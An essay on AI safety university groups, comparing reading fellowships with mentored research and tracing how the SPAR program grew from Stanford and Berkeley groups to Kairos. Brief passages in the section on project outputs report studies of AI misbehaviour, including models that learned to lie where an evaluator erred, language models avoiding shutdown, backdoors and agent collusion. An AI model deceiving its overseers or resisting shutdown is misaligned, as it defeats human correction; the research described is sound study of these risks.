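# Mentored research at university AI safety groups and the origin of SPAR

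## Why did some organizers want students to do research as well as read?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm on the scale of human extinction. The field does much of its recruiting through campus groups, which are university student organizations that try to bring other students into the field. Most of these groups start newcomers on a reading fellowship, a course of several weeks in which a small cohort reads and discusses AI safety texts. Some groups also offer mentored research, in which students spend some months on a research question under someone with more research experience. The largest mentored research program is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which matches students and other early-career participants (mentees) with researchers who propose and supervise projects (mentors). "Alignment" here means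 getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. SPAR grew out of campus groups at Stanford and Berkeley. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that now runs it, expected in September 2026 to accept well over 500 mentees in its next round.

In June 2022, one organizer could find only 16 student groups with substantial AI safety activities, and many of those were effective altruism clubs (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which pools organizers' experience, put the number of AI safety groups at about 70. The case for having these groups rests partly on a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common career influence. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026) cites that survey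 and notes that only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group. But a survey of people already in the field can't show how many of them would have entered it anyway, and the evidence below has the same problem.

### What happens in a reading fellowship

The standard curriculum came out of Cambridge, England. In late 2020 the AI safety community there had one regular activity, a discussion group whose members read a paper and talked about it. Newcomers lacked the background and drifted off, and the people who knew the subject well learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to put the material into a sensible order, and the local effective altruism organization built an online course around his list. The course took the name AGI Safety Fundamentals, later AI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.)

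The recent cohort that Ngo described in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The organizers sorted participants into groups of four to six with similar prior knowledge. Each group met its facilitator for an hour and a half a week, having done the readings and one of two short exercises beforehand. The weeks went like this:

- Week 0 (optional): the basics of machine learning, with a lecture and group exercises in place of discussion.
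- Week 1: what AGI might be and when it might arrive.
- Week 2: how AI systems could come to have goals that their designers did not want.
- Week 3: how such systems could cause a catastrophe, and what kinds of solution people have proposed.
- Week 4: training AI on human demonstrations and human feedback.
- Week 5: breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check.
- Week 6: other lines of research, among them interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.
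- Week 7: AI governance.
- Week 8, about a month later: participants present a project of their own choice.

In Week 2, for example, the assigned reading was a blog post on systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, the introduction to a paper on how trained systems might acquire goals of their own, two sections of a report on power-seeking AI and a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Ngo's time estimates for these add up to just under two hours.

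Ngo wanted the closing project to get participants "to go beyond just reading and discussing existing ideas", so the course included something like research from early on. In the summer 2021 round, the project was optional and involved about ten hours of work over four weeks. Many participants said afterwards that they had wanted more time or more help from someone who knew the area. Student organizers at Harvard and MIT then adapted the course for in-person groups and dropped the project. In their version, which they described in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* and recommended to other campuses, students meet eight times for two hours and alternate between reading silently and discussing what they have just read, with no homework. MIT AI Alignment's spring 2026 course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), still runs for eight weeks in small sections, with no work between meetings.

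The reading fellowship probably caught on because it hardly needs people who can supervise research, and campus groups are usually short of them. Someone else has already chosen the texts and written the discussion prompts, so a facilitator only has to know the readings and keep a conversation going. Students can join without being able to program, and many want to. The organizers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the two groups had over 230 applicants in fall 2022 and enrolled about 130 in 13 weekly sections. About 60 were still attending at the start of December.

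Those who stayed seem to have taken it seriously. At Harvard, participants' average rating of how much they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 out of 10 before the course to 7.4 after. The organizers warned that selection probably explains part of the rise. Fewer than half of participants had answered the first survey, around 40% dropped out, and students who left because they lost interest were unlikely to be counted in the second average.

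The Harvard and MIT organizers had meant to spend more of that semester on machine learning training and on supporting research. They had so many good applicants that they ran introductory sections instead. They listed "excessive focus on intro programming" among their mistakes, because it left too little for the members who already knew the basics.

### The Stanford plan

In spring 2022, Stanford's effective altruism group ran a reading fellowship, along with talks and retreats on AI. Several core members came away persuaded that AI was the most pressing problem in the world. But organizers noticed that more reading would not help these members act on that conviction. Gabe Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life* (2022), described "a big gap" between being convinced and feeling that they had the skills and opportunities to do something about the problem.

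Mukobi's essay was a plan for a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), for the academic year 2022-23. It had four phases:

- Talent Pool. Reach students far outside effective altruism through mailing lists and announcements in lectures, and get them to an introductory session with free food and books.
- Funnel. Put nearly everyone who is still interested through a reading fellowship, usually Ngo's technical curriculum or its governance counterpart.
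- Pipeline. Make core members of those who finish, stay interested and look promising to the organizers, then help them build skills until they have a job in the field.
- Network. Keep graduates and professionals in touch with the group, so that they come back as advisers and speakers.

The reading fellowship in this scheme both teaches students and filters them. Mukobi expected a significant number to discover that they did not want to work in AI safety. He was content with that because such wide outreach was bound to bring in people who did not fit, but he worried about losing promising students to boredom, a full timetable or forgotten readings. Students who already knew the arguments could skip the fellowship. Campus groups still use the course as a filter. MIT AI Alignment, for example, asks applicants for membership to have completed it or to have equivalent experience.

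His calculations also show why groups put their hours into the Funnel. An organizer with ten hours a week could spend four running two reading groups of eight students each, two and a half on half-hour individual meetings with five core members, and the rest on an event. That gives each reading-group student fifteen minutes and each core member thirty, and leaves no time to supervise research.

Mukobi hoped that core members would run experiments and write policy papers while still at university, and he assumed that some students hold back because they feel they need a mentor. Oddly, given the gap he had identified, he planned to center the group on a weekly coworking session rather than mentored research. Students would state their goals in front of each other at the session and get regular one-on-one advice alongside it, but nobody would give them a research question and check on it every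 week.

He acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. In a note added on 15 June 2023, he wrote that SAIA had finished a quite successful first year but had diverged significantly from some of the plans. The essay is therefore good evidence of what a thoughtful organizer believed in 2022, but not of what SAIA went on to do.

### The Berkeley argument

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) reached the conclusion that Mukobi's plan had stopped short of. In spring 2023 it ran a round of SPAR, borrowing the name and much of the material from SAIA, and it explained its reasons in a report that August (BASIS, 2023).

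BASIS thought a primary purpose of campus groups was to produce researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what its participants would have done without it. By this standard, students who would have found AI safety through a blog anyway don't count toward that purpose, nor do those who enjoy the course and then go to work at a bank.

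Nearly all groups had copied AI Safety Fundamentals as their introductory program. BASIS saw no option nearly as widespread for technically strong students who had completed it and wanted to go further.

Later accounts from other campuses mostly agree. At the University of British Columbia, more than 50 people took part in the group's programs in its first academic year, but Thorsteinson, in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* (2025), found it hard to turn interest into action and could not say with confidence what the programs had done for anyone's career. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative was large and well established by the time of its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026), but it still saw no obvious next step for students who finish its fellowship. They generally do not meet the standard for a selective research fellowship such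 as MATS, and few professors work on safety.

*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an earlier retrospective from Georgia Tech's organizers, estimated that over 90% of the group's engaged members had come through the fellowship but that under 20% of fellows became engaged members. These percentages don't show why most fellows didn't. They may have decided that AI safety was not for them, which is the filtering Mukobi wanted. But if many would have stayed for a decent project, BASIS is right and the group is losing researchers. Georgia Tech's organizers have wondered whether the missing next step is actually useful, since people will need initiative sooner or later.

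Even if the gap is real, research may not be the only way to fill it. BASIS acknowledged this but claimed that research had three advantages. Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

One argument is that research helps with recruitment, because many of the strongest students would rather do research than join the other kinds of program that might introduce them to AI safety. That is plausible, but it brings more people into the field only if these students would otherwise have gone elsewhere and the project leaves them wanting to stay. Most of the Berkeley projects asked for solid experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, and anyone with that experience could probably have found a place in an ordinary machine learning lab. SPAR could therefore change the subject of such a student's research more than whether they did any. How often a program does this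 is unknown. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), could find no study of what proportion of people would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship.

BASIS also hoped the projects would produce valuable research. That would require students to get something useful done in a semester alongside their classes, and the result would have to be worth more than whatever the mentor would otherwise have done with the time. BASIS was optimistic about finding mentors because it thought many researchers had "implementation-ready" ideas but no team to carry them out. It also thought graduate students could supervise undergraduates well enough, even though MATS mostly relied on established researchers. An organizer replying to questions under the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* was less hopeful about results, and guessed that the value of their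 own mentored projects lay mostly in what the students learned. He had told students when pitching some of these projects that the work was unlikely to be useful for alignment.

The last argument is that a project helps show who might become a researcher. A semester of research should teach a student more about their fit than eight weeks of discussion, and it gives a mentor concrete work to judge. But a bad semester is informative only if it usually reflects the student. A capable beginner can fail because the question was vague or the mentor stopped answering messages, and the same Harvard and MIT organizer feared that poorly mentored projects would put students off AI safety as a whole. He advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning instead. A project also reveals less when mentors have already picked applicants with research experience, since much of the sorting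 has happened by then.

Of the three reasons, BASIS could most easily have done without the hope for useful results. A project that produces nothing publishable can still attract a good student and show them that they like the work. If the aim is to gain new researchers, recruitment and fit are the main reasons for having students do research.

### Clymer's version, and what Berkeley kept

Josh Clymer, who had handled marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group, went further than BASIS. One of his group's posters had invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but the talented machine learning students did not. Clymer thought that ambitious students want to build careers and that an evening of philosophical discussion does little to help them do so, so AI safety groups should imitate career clubs.

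Clymer's model was ML@Berkeley, a machine learning club of about 50 students who each put in 15 hours a week on projects and courses. Neither members nor organizers are paid, and the club accepts around 7% of applicants. In return, members work with other strong students on projects that often lead to published papers. Clymer also thought that hard technical work would identify talent better than conversation, and that groups should let many people try research and then invest in those who do well.

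The example does not fit that last idea well, because a club that turns away 93% of its applicants has done most of its selecting before anyone has tried anything. ML@Berkeley also offers a route into machine learning careers in general, so its popularity shows that students will work very hard for career advantage, but not that they would do so for AI safety. Clymer's other example is more relevant. Organizers at the University of Southern California (USC) packed an introductory curriculum with technical projects and drew 30 students in their first semester, all with strong machine learning backgrounds. One of the USC organizers later reported, in a comment on the Harvard and MIT update, that students seemed to like the coding assignments better than the conceptual readings. The readings made a better case that AGI could be catastrophic, and a good chunk of the members still did not believe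 it.

Clymer wanted groups to start with research projects and to stop making discussion their main activity. He did not want to abolish discussion, which he thought might suit future conceptual researchers well. Other organizers asked how they would tell who cared about safety if projects came first.

Because its reading group had begun only in fall 2022, BASIS let students into SPAR who had never studied AI safety. It required them to take its DeCal, a student-led course at Berkeley, unless they already knew the subject to about the depth of AI Safety Fundamentals. Newcomers at Berkeley therefore did their reading and research in the same semester, whereas Mukobi would have had them finish reading before moving on. BASIS believed that combining the two had made its members much stronger technically, though it gave no measurements.

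## How did SPAR begin, and how has it changed?

BASIS designed its spring 2023 round by borrowing from two student groups that already had supervised research programs, one at Oxford and one at Stanford.

### Oxford's Labs

Students at Oxford founded a group for technical AI safety in January 2022. They launched it as part of an AI group rather than an effective altruism group, and found that this reached a much larger technical audience. By that September they had held nine talks, signed up 65 people for a reading fellowship and started a series of supervised student projects called Labs.

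Labs used only about an hour a week of an expert supervisor's time, and the student organizers actively helped assign the work. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the organizers wrote that this seemed effective both for developing students and for producing output. They thought it would be particularly valuable if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back.

There is little evidence for this. The organizers' short public summary gives attendance figures for the talks and the reading fellowship but none for Labs. They later added a note that they no longer endorsed everything in the summary, and they made the longer document it summarized private, so it is hard to tell whether they had changed their minds about Labs. They can't have rejected the idea completely, because AI Safety Hub continued to run the projects.

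An hour a week from an expert is probably enough only if somebody else understands the research well enough to break it into tasks and notice when a result looks wrong. An organizer who can do that is nearly qualified to be a mentor, and few campus groups have many such people.

### Stanford's program

SAIA called its version the Supervised Program in Alignment Research. In a footnote to its report, BASIS thanked Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher of SAIA for sharing "a number of invaluable resources" from the program.

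SAIA does not seem to have published an account of the program, so its size, mentors and results are unclear. Mukobi's plan for the group centered on a weekly coworking session, so the program may be one of the ways SAIA departed from that plan during its first year. It is also hard for anyone outside the two groups to tell how much of the Berkeley design was new.

### The spring 2023 round

BASIS began preparing about a month before the semester. Its organizers wrote to AI safety researchers in and around Berkeley and San Francisco, asking each for a project and the qualifications applicants would need. One organizer expected three to five projects, but 12 researchers sent proposals. All 12 appear in the final list of 11 projects, with two sharing a project, so BASIS does not seem to have turned any mentor away.

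Three of the mentors came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley, and three from FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. One came from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and one from the AI company Anthropic. The other four listed SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, among their affiliations. They were presumably scholars there, which would mean that a third of SPAR's mentors were being mentored themselves or recently had been.

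The projects varied. Marius Hobbhahn's team used very small neural networks to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model. Asa Cooper Stickland proposed to study how far language models "know what they don't know". Erik Jenner wanted a literature review. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered open-source software projects meant to build research engineering skills.

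Berkeley students had about a week to apply before the January 25 deadline. BASIS noted that technology clubs at Berkeley typically have a similarly short timetable. A separate form with the same deadline was open to the wider AI safety community.

Mentors accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley applicants (50%) and 21 of the 62 from elsewhere (34%), or 38 of 96 overall (40%). Mentors received the Berkeley applications first, which BASIS acknowledged was an advantage, so the higher rate does not show that the Berkeley applicants were better. Even in this first round, 55% of the participants came from outside Berkeley, although a campus group ran the program.

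At BASIS, each mentor decided how many people to take and how to choose them, and many held interviews. The people they chose generally had good research experience in machine learning.

Some parts of the program depended on the university. Participants new to AI safety had to take BASIS's student-led course. Berkeley students could earn research credits through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who was BASIS's faculty advisor. BASIS and SAIA held a weekend retreat where researchers gave talks and answered questions, and the semester ended with project presentations.

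BASIS acknowledged its mistakes, most of which came from the late start. The organizers had not planned each step of the application process, and they spent a lot of time relaying emails between applicants and mentors. One person did most of this work and did not manage to delegate it. The organizers also had hardly any time to advertise. One of them went to another computer science club's social event and met students who liked the program but already had other commitments. BASIS also decided not to apply for funding, partly because it had heard that similar programs had failed to get any. As a result, it could not immediately reimburse participants for computing costs.

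Most of these problems are easy to fix with more time and some money. A harder one was keeping track of projects in the middle of the semester. The organizers had little to do then, which they contrasted with Oxford, where organizers were busy assigning tasks. But this also left them less able to see which projects were going off track, and they wanted to be better informed in future. BASIS did not report how many projects went wrong or how many of the 38 participants finished.

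Oxford's organizers had done more of the work so that the expert could spend less time, while Berkeley's saved their own time by leaving projects to the mentors. Either approach can work, but if the mentor and the organizers both put very little time into a project, nobody with experience is watching the students.

### More mentors, and how SPAR differed from MATS

Many campus groups had tried research programs on a smaller scale. According to BASIS, they generally had too little organizer time and trouble finding mentors to oversee projects. BASIS thought one program for many universities could ease both problems. A single team would handle proposals and applications for everyone, so a group with no safety researchers nearby would not have to find its own mentors. A researcher would write one proposal and could choose from students at many universities. BASIS hoped the larger pool would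 let mentors be very selective, and that this would attract senior mentors too.

Central administration saves work, but it does not add supervisors, so BASIS set a lower bar for mentors than MATS did. Graduate students and even some MATS scholars could lead projects if they had an exciting idea and were willing to guide undergraduates.

MATS had slightly more participants per mentor than SPAR's Berkeley round. Its summer 2023 round had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*, or four fellows per mentor, compared with about three at Berkeley. The programs differed more in who took part and how much time they had. MATS fellows did four weeks of remote training and eight weeks of research in Berkeley, and an extension lasted a further four months. MATS reported that 30% of them were students and 88% had at least a bachelor's degree. SPAR participants at Berkeley were fitting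 research around their classes.

SPAR and MATS now also differ in the funding they offer participants. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, along with housing, meals and travel. In June 2026, Kairos was still considering whether to pay SPAR mentees. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes the core of MATS as a 12-week full-time research sprint, while SPAR has remained part-time. Someone who can't leave a degree or a job for three months can do SPAR but not MATS, though they will get much less research done in a week.

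AI Safety Camp resembles SPAR more closely, and a reader of BASIS's report asked what the main difference was. In spring 2023, SPAR differed by offering course credit, giving Berkeley applicants a head start and following the semester timetable. The two programs are much more alike today. AI Safety Camp described its 2026 edition as a three-month online program in which participants form teams to work on projects that the organizers have already selected, which roughly describes SPAR too. The camp does seem to accept a wider range of projects, since one of its 2026 teams planned to create a YouTube channel of short videos. SPAR looks for research projects, and its mentors must explain how their project would help reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

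### From Berkeley to Kairos

In fall 2023, campus groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized SPAR together, beginning the program that BASIS had wanted. SPAR said it took applications in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters. The first wave alone had 18 projects, up from 11 in the spring, and most were in alignment research. Gaurav Sett, who announced the second wave, hoped for more projects in governance and engineering. Undergraduates and junior graduate students anywhere in the world could apply.

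SPAR asked these mentors for at least one hour a week. They could be heavily involved, or they could act as consultants and let the students manage the project. Oxford's mentors also gave an hour, but SPAR did not guarantee that its organizers would be as active as Oxford's. SPAR's organizers offered mentors some help with project management, but a beginner on a consultative project could still have had very little supervision.

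By spring 2024, SPAR had a firmer structure, with midterm and final reports, separate feedback reports and a provisional date for a poster session. SPAR did not say why it had added the reports, but organizers would have learned from them at least some of what they had missed the year before. The page with the timetable also described a volunteer program for "students and professionals".

That summer, the student groups stopped running SPAR. SPAR announced that "a small team outside the university organizing ecosystem" had taken over and that the program was expanding beyond university students. The round ran online from June to September. The announcement gave no reason for the change, but running such a program alongside classes is a lot of work for students, and in 2023 SPAR had relied heavily on one of them.

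The arrangement lasted only a few months. In late 2024 Kairos introduced itself as the new home of SPAR, which it said was on its fifth iteration. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) explains that Kairos took charge from the spring 2025 round. Kairos also took over a program, begun at the Centre for Effective Altruism, that mentored organizers of campus groups. SPAR had therefore moved from the campus groups to an organization that exists partly to support them. In fall 2025 Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gave funding and mentorship to 65 organizers from 51 universities.

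### Growth since 2025

| Round | Run by | Projects | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | BASIS | 11 | 38 |
| Fall 2023 | Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford | 18 in the first wave | – |
| Spring 2025 | Kairos | 46 | more than 160 |
| Fall 2025 | Kairos | 80 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | Kairos | 137 | more than 400 |

These numbers come from the organizers and are not all directly comparable. SPAR advertised the 46 projects of spring 2025 to applicants, while the figure of 160 comes from its invitation to the closing event. For fall 2025, SPAR expected a little over 200 mentees, and Kairos later reported 309, in 55 countries. The project count for spring 2026 comes from SPAR's own list. The mentee count comes from Kairos' June 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, which lists more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors per round. None of the figures after 2023 shows how many people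 finished.

The number of SPAR projects grew twelvefold within three years, while teams stayed at roughly three or four mentees per project. SPAR grew by finding more mentors, which BASIS had said a central program would make possible.

Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *SPAR Spring 2026*, called that round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship to date and said that SPAR had not changed its admission bar for mentors since the round before. The written rules are some evidence that SPAR did not grow by accepting weaker mentors. In 2026 it generally looked for research experience equal to that of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars had to propose something close to their existing research, and undergraduates could be mentors only in exceptional cases. The minimum commitment had risen from one hour a week to two, and the upper end was ten.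 But credentials do not show how well people supervise, and SPAR has not published anything that would let outsiders compare mentors across rounds.

Mentors still choose their own mentees, as they did at Berkeley, and they can decline to take anyone. SPAR now requires regular written reports from mentees, and projects can apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing. At the end of the program, teams present their work at an online Demo Day. In 2025 the event included a career fair with organizations such as MATS and METR, which evaluates AI models.

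SPAR's projects also now cover much more than the alignment research in its name. In spring 2026, it listed about 58 projects under alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 under policy and governance, about 21 under security, 18 under mechanistic interpretability, 11 under biosecurity, 7 under the philosophy of AI and 6 under AI welfare. Some projects were in more than one category, so these counts add up to more than the total. One team at Berkeley planned to look inside a model for signs of deception and halt it before it acted. Another project was about whether AI systems should have economic rights. SPAR generally rules out laboratory work in biosecurity because everyone is remote.

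Applicants can be undergraduates, PhD students or working professionals, and they commit between 5 and 20 hours a week. SPAR does not require research experience and says many successful mentees had none, although individual mentors can still ask for particular skills. In spring 2023, most projects called for strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning. SPAR does not mention the required course, the credit or the retreat in its recent announcements. The move online has greatly helped students at universities with no safety researchers, but they now compete for places with people well into their careers.

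### The fall 2026 round

In January 2026, Kairos told applicants in *Kairos's Quick takes* (2026) that there would probably be no further round until the fall. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Mentor a SPAR Fall 2026 Research Project* lists July 17 as the deadline for mentors to propose projects. Mentees had until August 18 to apply. Kairos does not appear to have published how many projects or mentees were in the round. If it followed the previous fall's calendar, which ran from September 15 to December 20, the projects were still under way in early December.

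In the June advertisement, Kairos wrote that SPAR had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it" and offered $170,000 to $230,000 a year for someone to run it. The new head would decide whether to pay mentors or mentees, whether to add a third round each year and whether to make "higher-touch research management" part of the program. Kairos wrote that a more ambitious SPAR would probably involve hiring research managers. BASIS had wanted closer contact with 11 projects, and Kairos now has more than 110 to keep track of.

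## What have mentored projects produced?

In its report, BASIS listed three public write-ups from the spring 2023 round and called the list incomplete. The language models in these write-ups are long out of date, but the write-ups still show what a mentor and a few part-time participants could do in about a semester.

### The Berkeley write-ups

Kellin Pelrine of FAR AI proposed a project on detecting and correcting misinformation in large datasets. GPT-4 came out in the middle of the semester, and the team started using it. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues showed that, in several settings and languages, GPT-4 could judge whether a statement is true better than earlier methods could. It also failed in different ways from RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model. Some statements can't be judged without more context, so the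 team published a dataset of paired English and French statements, labeled by whether each gives enough context to check.

Pelrine and colleagues first presented the work in July 2023 at a workshop for student research, with five authors. By December it had eight authors and had been accepted at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Pelrine led the project and is the first author of both versions, and the authors thank the Berkeley program for getting it started. SPAR therefore helped bring about a proper publication, but students did not produce it by themselves. The subject is also not closely related to catastrophic risk, and under SPAR's current rules Pelrine would have had to explain the connection.

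Another write-up is about how to test explanations of neural networks. Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of a network detects whether a sentence is negative and that a later part uses the answer. A common test is to copy the activity of the first part from a run on one sentence into a run on another, then see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared three ways of doing this and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects:

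- The method of Geiger and colleagues makes matching swaps in the network and in the explanation, then compares only the final outputs. An explanation can include machinery that the network doesn't have and still pass, provided the machinery never affects the output.
- Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that should change nothing if the explanation is right. An "explanation" which claims that every detail of the network matters allows no swaps, so it always passes.
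- Locally consistent abstractions check one step of the computation at a time. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages them, an explanation that mentions only one copy will often pass here and fail the other tests.

So an explanation that passes one of these tests may still be wrong. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing's limit on which swaps are allowed was not fundamental, but that nobody had yet written up the extension.

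Leon Lang's project was originally about reinforcement learning agents (systems trained by reward) that evade shutdown. It produced *Evaluating Language Model Behaviors for Shutdown Avoidance in Textual Scenarios* (2023), by Simon Lermen, Teun van der Weij and Lang, so the team seems to have switched to language models. Lang is listed last, where machine learning papers usually put the supervisor. The paper's subject is the closest of the three to the concerns that motivate the field, since people can't easily correct an AI system that resists being turned off.

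### The Labs papers

The record for Labs is fuller. In summer 2023, AI Safety Hub ran five projects with 22 participants in teams of four or five (the program allowed three to five). They worked part-time or full-time for 12 weeks, unpaid because the organizers lacked funding, and aimed to finish with a paper in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop. The teams studied:

- Deception. One team trained language models with an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learned to lie. Larger models needed fewer of these mistakes to learn from, and they aimed their lies at the cases the evaluator got wrong.
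- Collusion. Another defined what it means for learning agents to collude and proposed three ways to change a repeated prisoner's dilemma that provably reduce it.
- Probes for truth. Contrast-Consistent Search trains a simple probe on a model's internal activity to tell true sentences from false ones, without labeled examples. The team found a different training objective that gives similar probes, which helps explain what the method picks up. Their version still needed labeled data to set one parameter, and avoiding labels had been much of the method's appeal.
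- Goals for reinforcement learning. A theoretical project compared 17 ways of stating an agent's objective and worked out which of them can express tasks that others can't.
- Fine-tuning. The last team found that reinforcement learning makes a language model rely more on features that were already easy to extract before the training. Their largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and they cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

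Workshops at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference, accepted the papers on collusion, probes and fine-tuning. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, so this is a respectable but not exceptional result for 12 weeks of work. The other two papers were under review when AI Safety Hub reported these results.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2024) appeared as a poster at the main ICLR conference, which is about as selective as NeurIPS. Its first four authors are the four Labs participants, and their supervisor, Joar Skalse, is listed last. Of all the 2023 projects, this is probably the best evidence that beginners can do much of the work on a serious paper. It is unclear whether any conference accepted the deception paper.

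All five Labs projects had a paper at least under review within months, while BASIS listed write-ups from three of its 11 projects. The comparison is a little unfair to BASIS because its list was incomplete and at least one of its projects was never meant to produce a paper. Labs participants could also work full-time over the summer, and AI Safety Hub managed their projects, while BASIS ran its projects during a semester of classes and left the mentors to manage them. Both differences should have helped Labs, but there were too few projects to tell which mattered more.

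### Papers and jobs since then

SPAR says that ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, have accepted its research, that *TIME* has covered it, and that mentees have received full-time job offers. It also says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees among the authors. At about the time of the fall 2025 round, Kairos reported on its home page that SPAR had supported more than 800 people and produced more than 50 publications.

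These two claims are hard to reconcile. SPAR had run five rounds before fall 2025. The three with published project counts had at least 75 projects in total, and the two rounds in 2024 added an unknown number. Fifty publications from 75 projects would be two for every three projects. If the 2024 rounds had 25 or more projects, the rate would be at most one for every two. Perhaps Kairos did not count preprints, or the latest projects have done better than the early ones. A list matching every project with its output would resolve the discrepancy.

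Projects can also be useful without a paper. A good policy review might help a government official even if it is never presented at a conference. At one Demo Day, SPAR showed more than 40 projects, including a review of frontier AI development in China and a study of whether someone could steal a model's weights by measuring the side effects of the chips it runs on.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a paper on how people and AI can do better together, came out of SPAR's fall 2025 round and involved paid volunteers recruited online. The paper credits SPAR with funding and help with recruiting, and states that the project "would not have existed without them". The researchers were in a good position to know, but this is one project, and without SPAR they might have spent those three months on a different safety project.

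Kairos reported in 2026 that about 80 people had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in one of its programs. It used an AI agent to search for former participants who now work in the field, and staff checked each case by hand. Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and it set a fairly high bar for which organizations counted. The 80 include people from all its programs, so the number who came through SPAR is unknown.

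In a job advertisement that September, Kairos said it had trained more than 1,200 people. Eighty is about 7% of that. This percentage is rough, partly because many participants are still at university and could not have taken a full-time job yet.

### Whose result is it?

Research output can be hard to attribute to one program. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, published at NeurIPS in 2024, found that whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends largely on one direction in its internal activity. The work built on a SPAR project, but Arditi, Obeso and colleagues produced the paper in MATS.

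If SPAR and MATS both count the paper, anyone adding up the field's output will count it twice. If only MATS counts it, SPAR gets no credit for a project that may have given the authors their question and their first experience of working on it. BASIS wanted SPAR to be a step for students who were not yet ready for programs like MATS. When that works, a count of SPAR publications will often miss a mentee's best research because it appears under another program's name.

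A program can also get too much credit for a write-up. BASIS's list of write-ups from SPAR includes the comparison of causal scrubbing with related methods, whose first author, Erik Jenner, was a SPAR mentor. He and his coauthors thank Dylan Xu and Joyee Chen for many conversations while the two were working on their SPAR project, but neither is an author. Xu and Chen may have learned a great deal from those conversations, but the post is better evidence of what a mentor can write while running a project than of what mentees can produce.

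### What reading fellowships report

Reading fellowships are not meant to produce papers, so organizers judge them by who stays involved. Georgia Tech's group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students in 2024-25, or 96 to 128 fellows. Its organizers estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, which would mean at most about 25 from those cohorts.

Their other estimate, that over 90% of engaged members had been fellows, mostly reflects how people join the group, so it does not strongly support the fellowship. If nearly everyone joins through the fellowship, nearly every engaged member will have taken it, whether it persuaded them or they were already persuaded when they arrived.

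At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh, who founded the AI safety group there, tried to measure persuasion directly. In the first and last sessions of their introductory program, they asked participants how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A score of 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement. According to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the results were:

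| | Responses | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 22 | 3.41 | 3.5 |
| Session 7 | 16 | 3.69 | 3.5 |

Even this small rise may not reflect a change of mind. The mean could have gone up just because less interested people left, and the answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a person's first answer with their last. If the 16 people at the end had given the same answers at the start, an average of about 2.7 among the other six would account for the whole difference. The larger rise at Harvard is harder to explain this way, but it has the same weakness.

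The result surprised Josh, who had half expected that good arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many students, since students often put little thought into choosing a career. He knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety, out of roughly 50 who had joined a program, and guessed that the group had influenced at least some of their career decisions.

The group also twice tried to add short projects to the course. Nobody completed one during the reading break, and only two people came to a one-day sprint in the week before finals. The founders blamed the timing and thought they should have made the project compulsory from the start. The sprint had no mentors, so this is weak evidence about mentored research, but it suggests that students who enjoy a reading course may not turn up for a project.

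The British Columbia figure of about seven in 50 (14%) can't be meaningfully compared with the 7% for Kairos. The British Columbia group's founders counted people they knew who were "actively working" in the field, while Kairos counted full-time jobs at organizations it considered central.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Mentors choose mentees who seem likely to do well. At Berkeley these were generally people with research experience. SPAR no longer requires any, but it has become much more competitive. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for the latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. People selected this way have a decent chance of publishing something or finding a job in the field, with or without SPAR.

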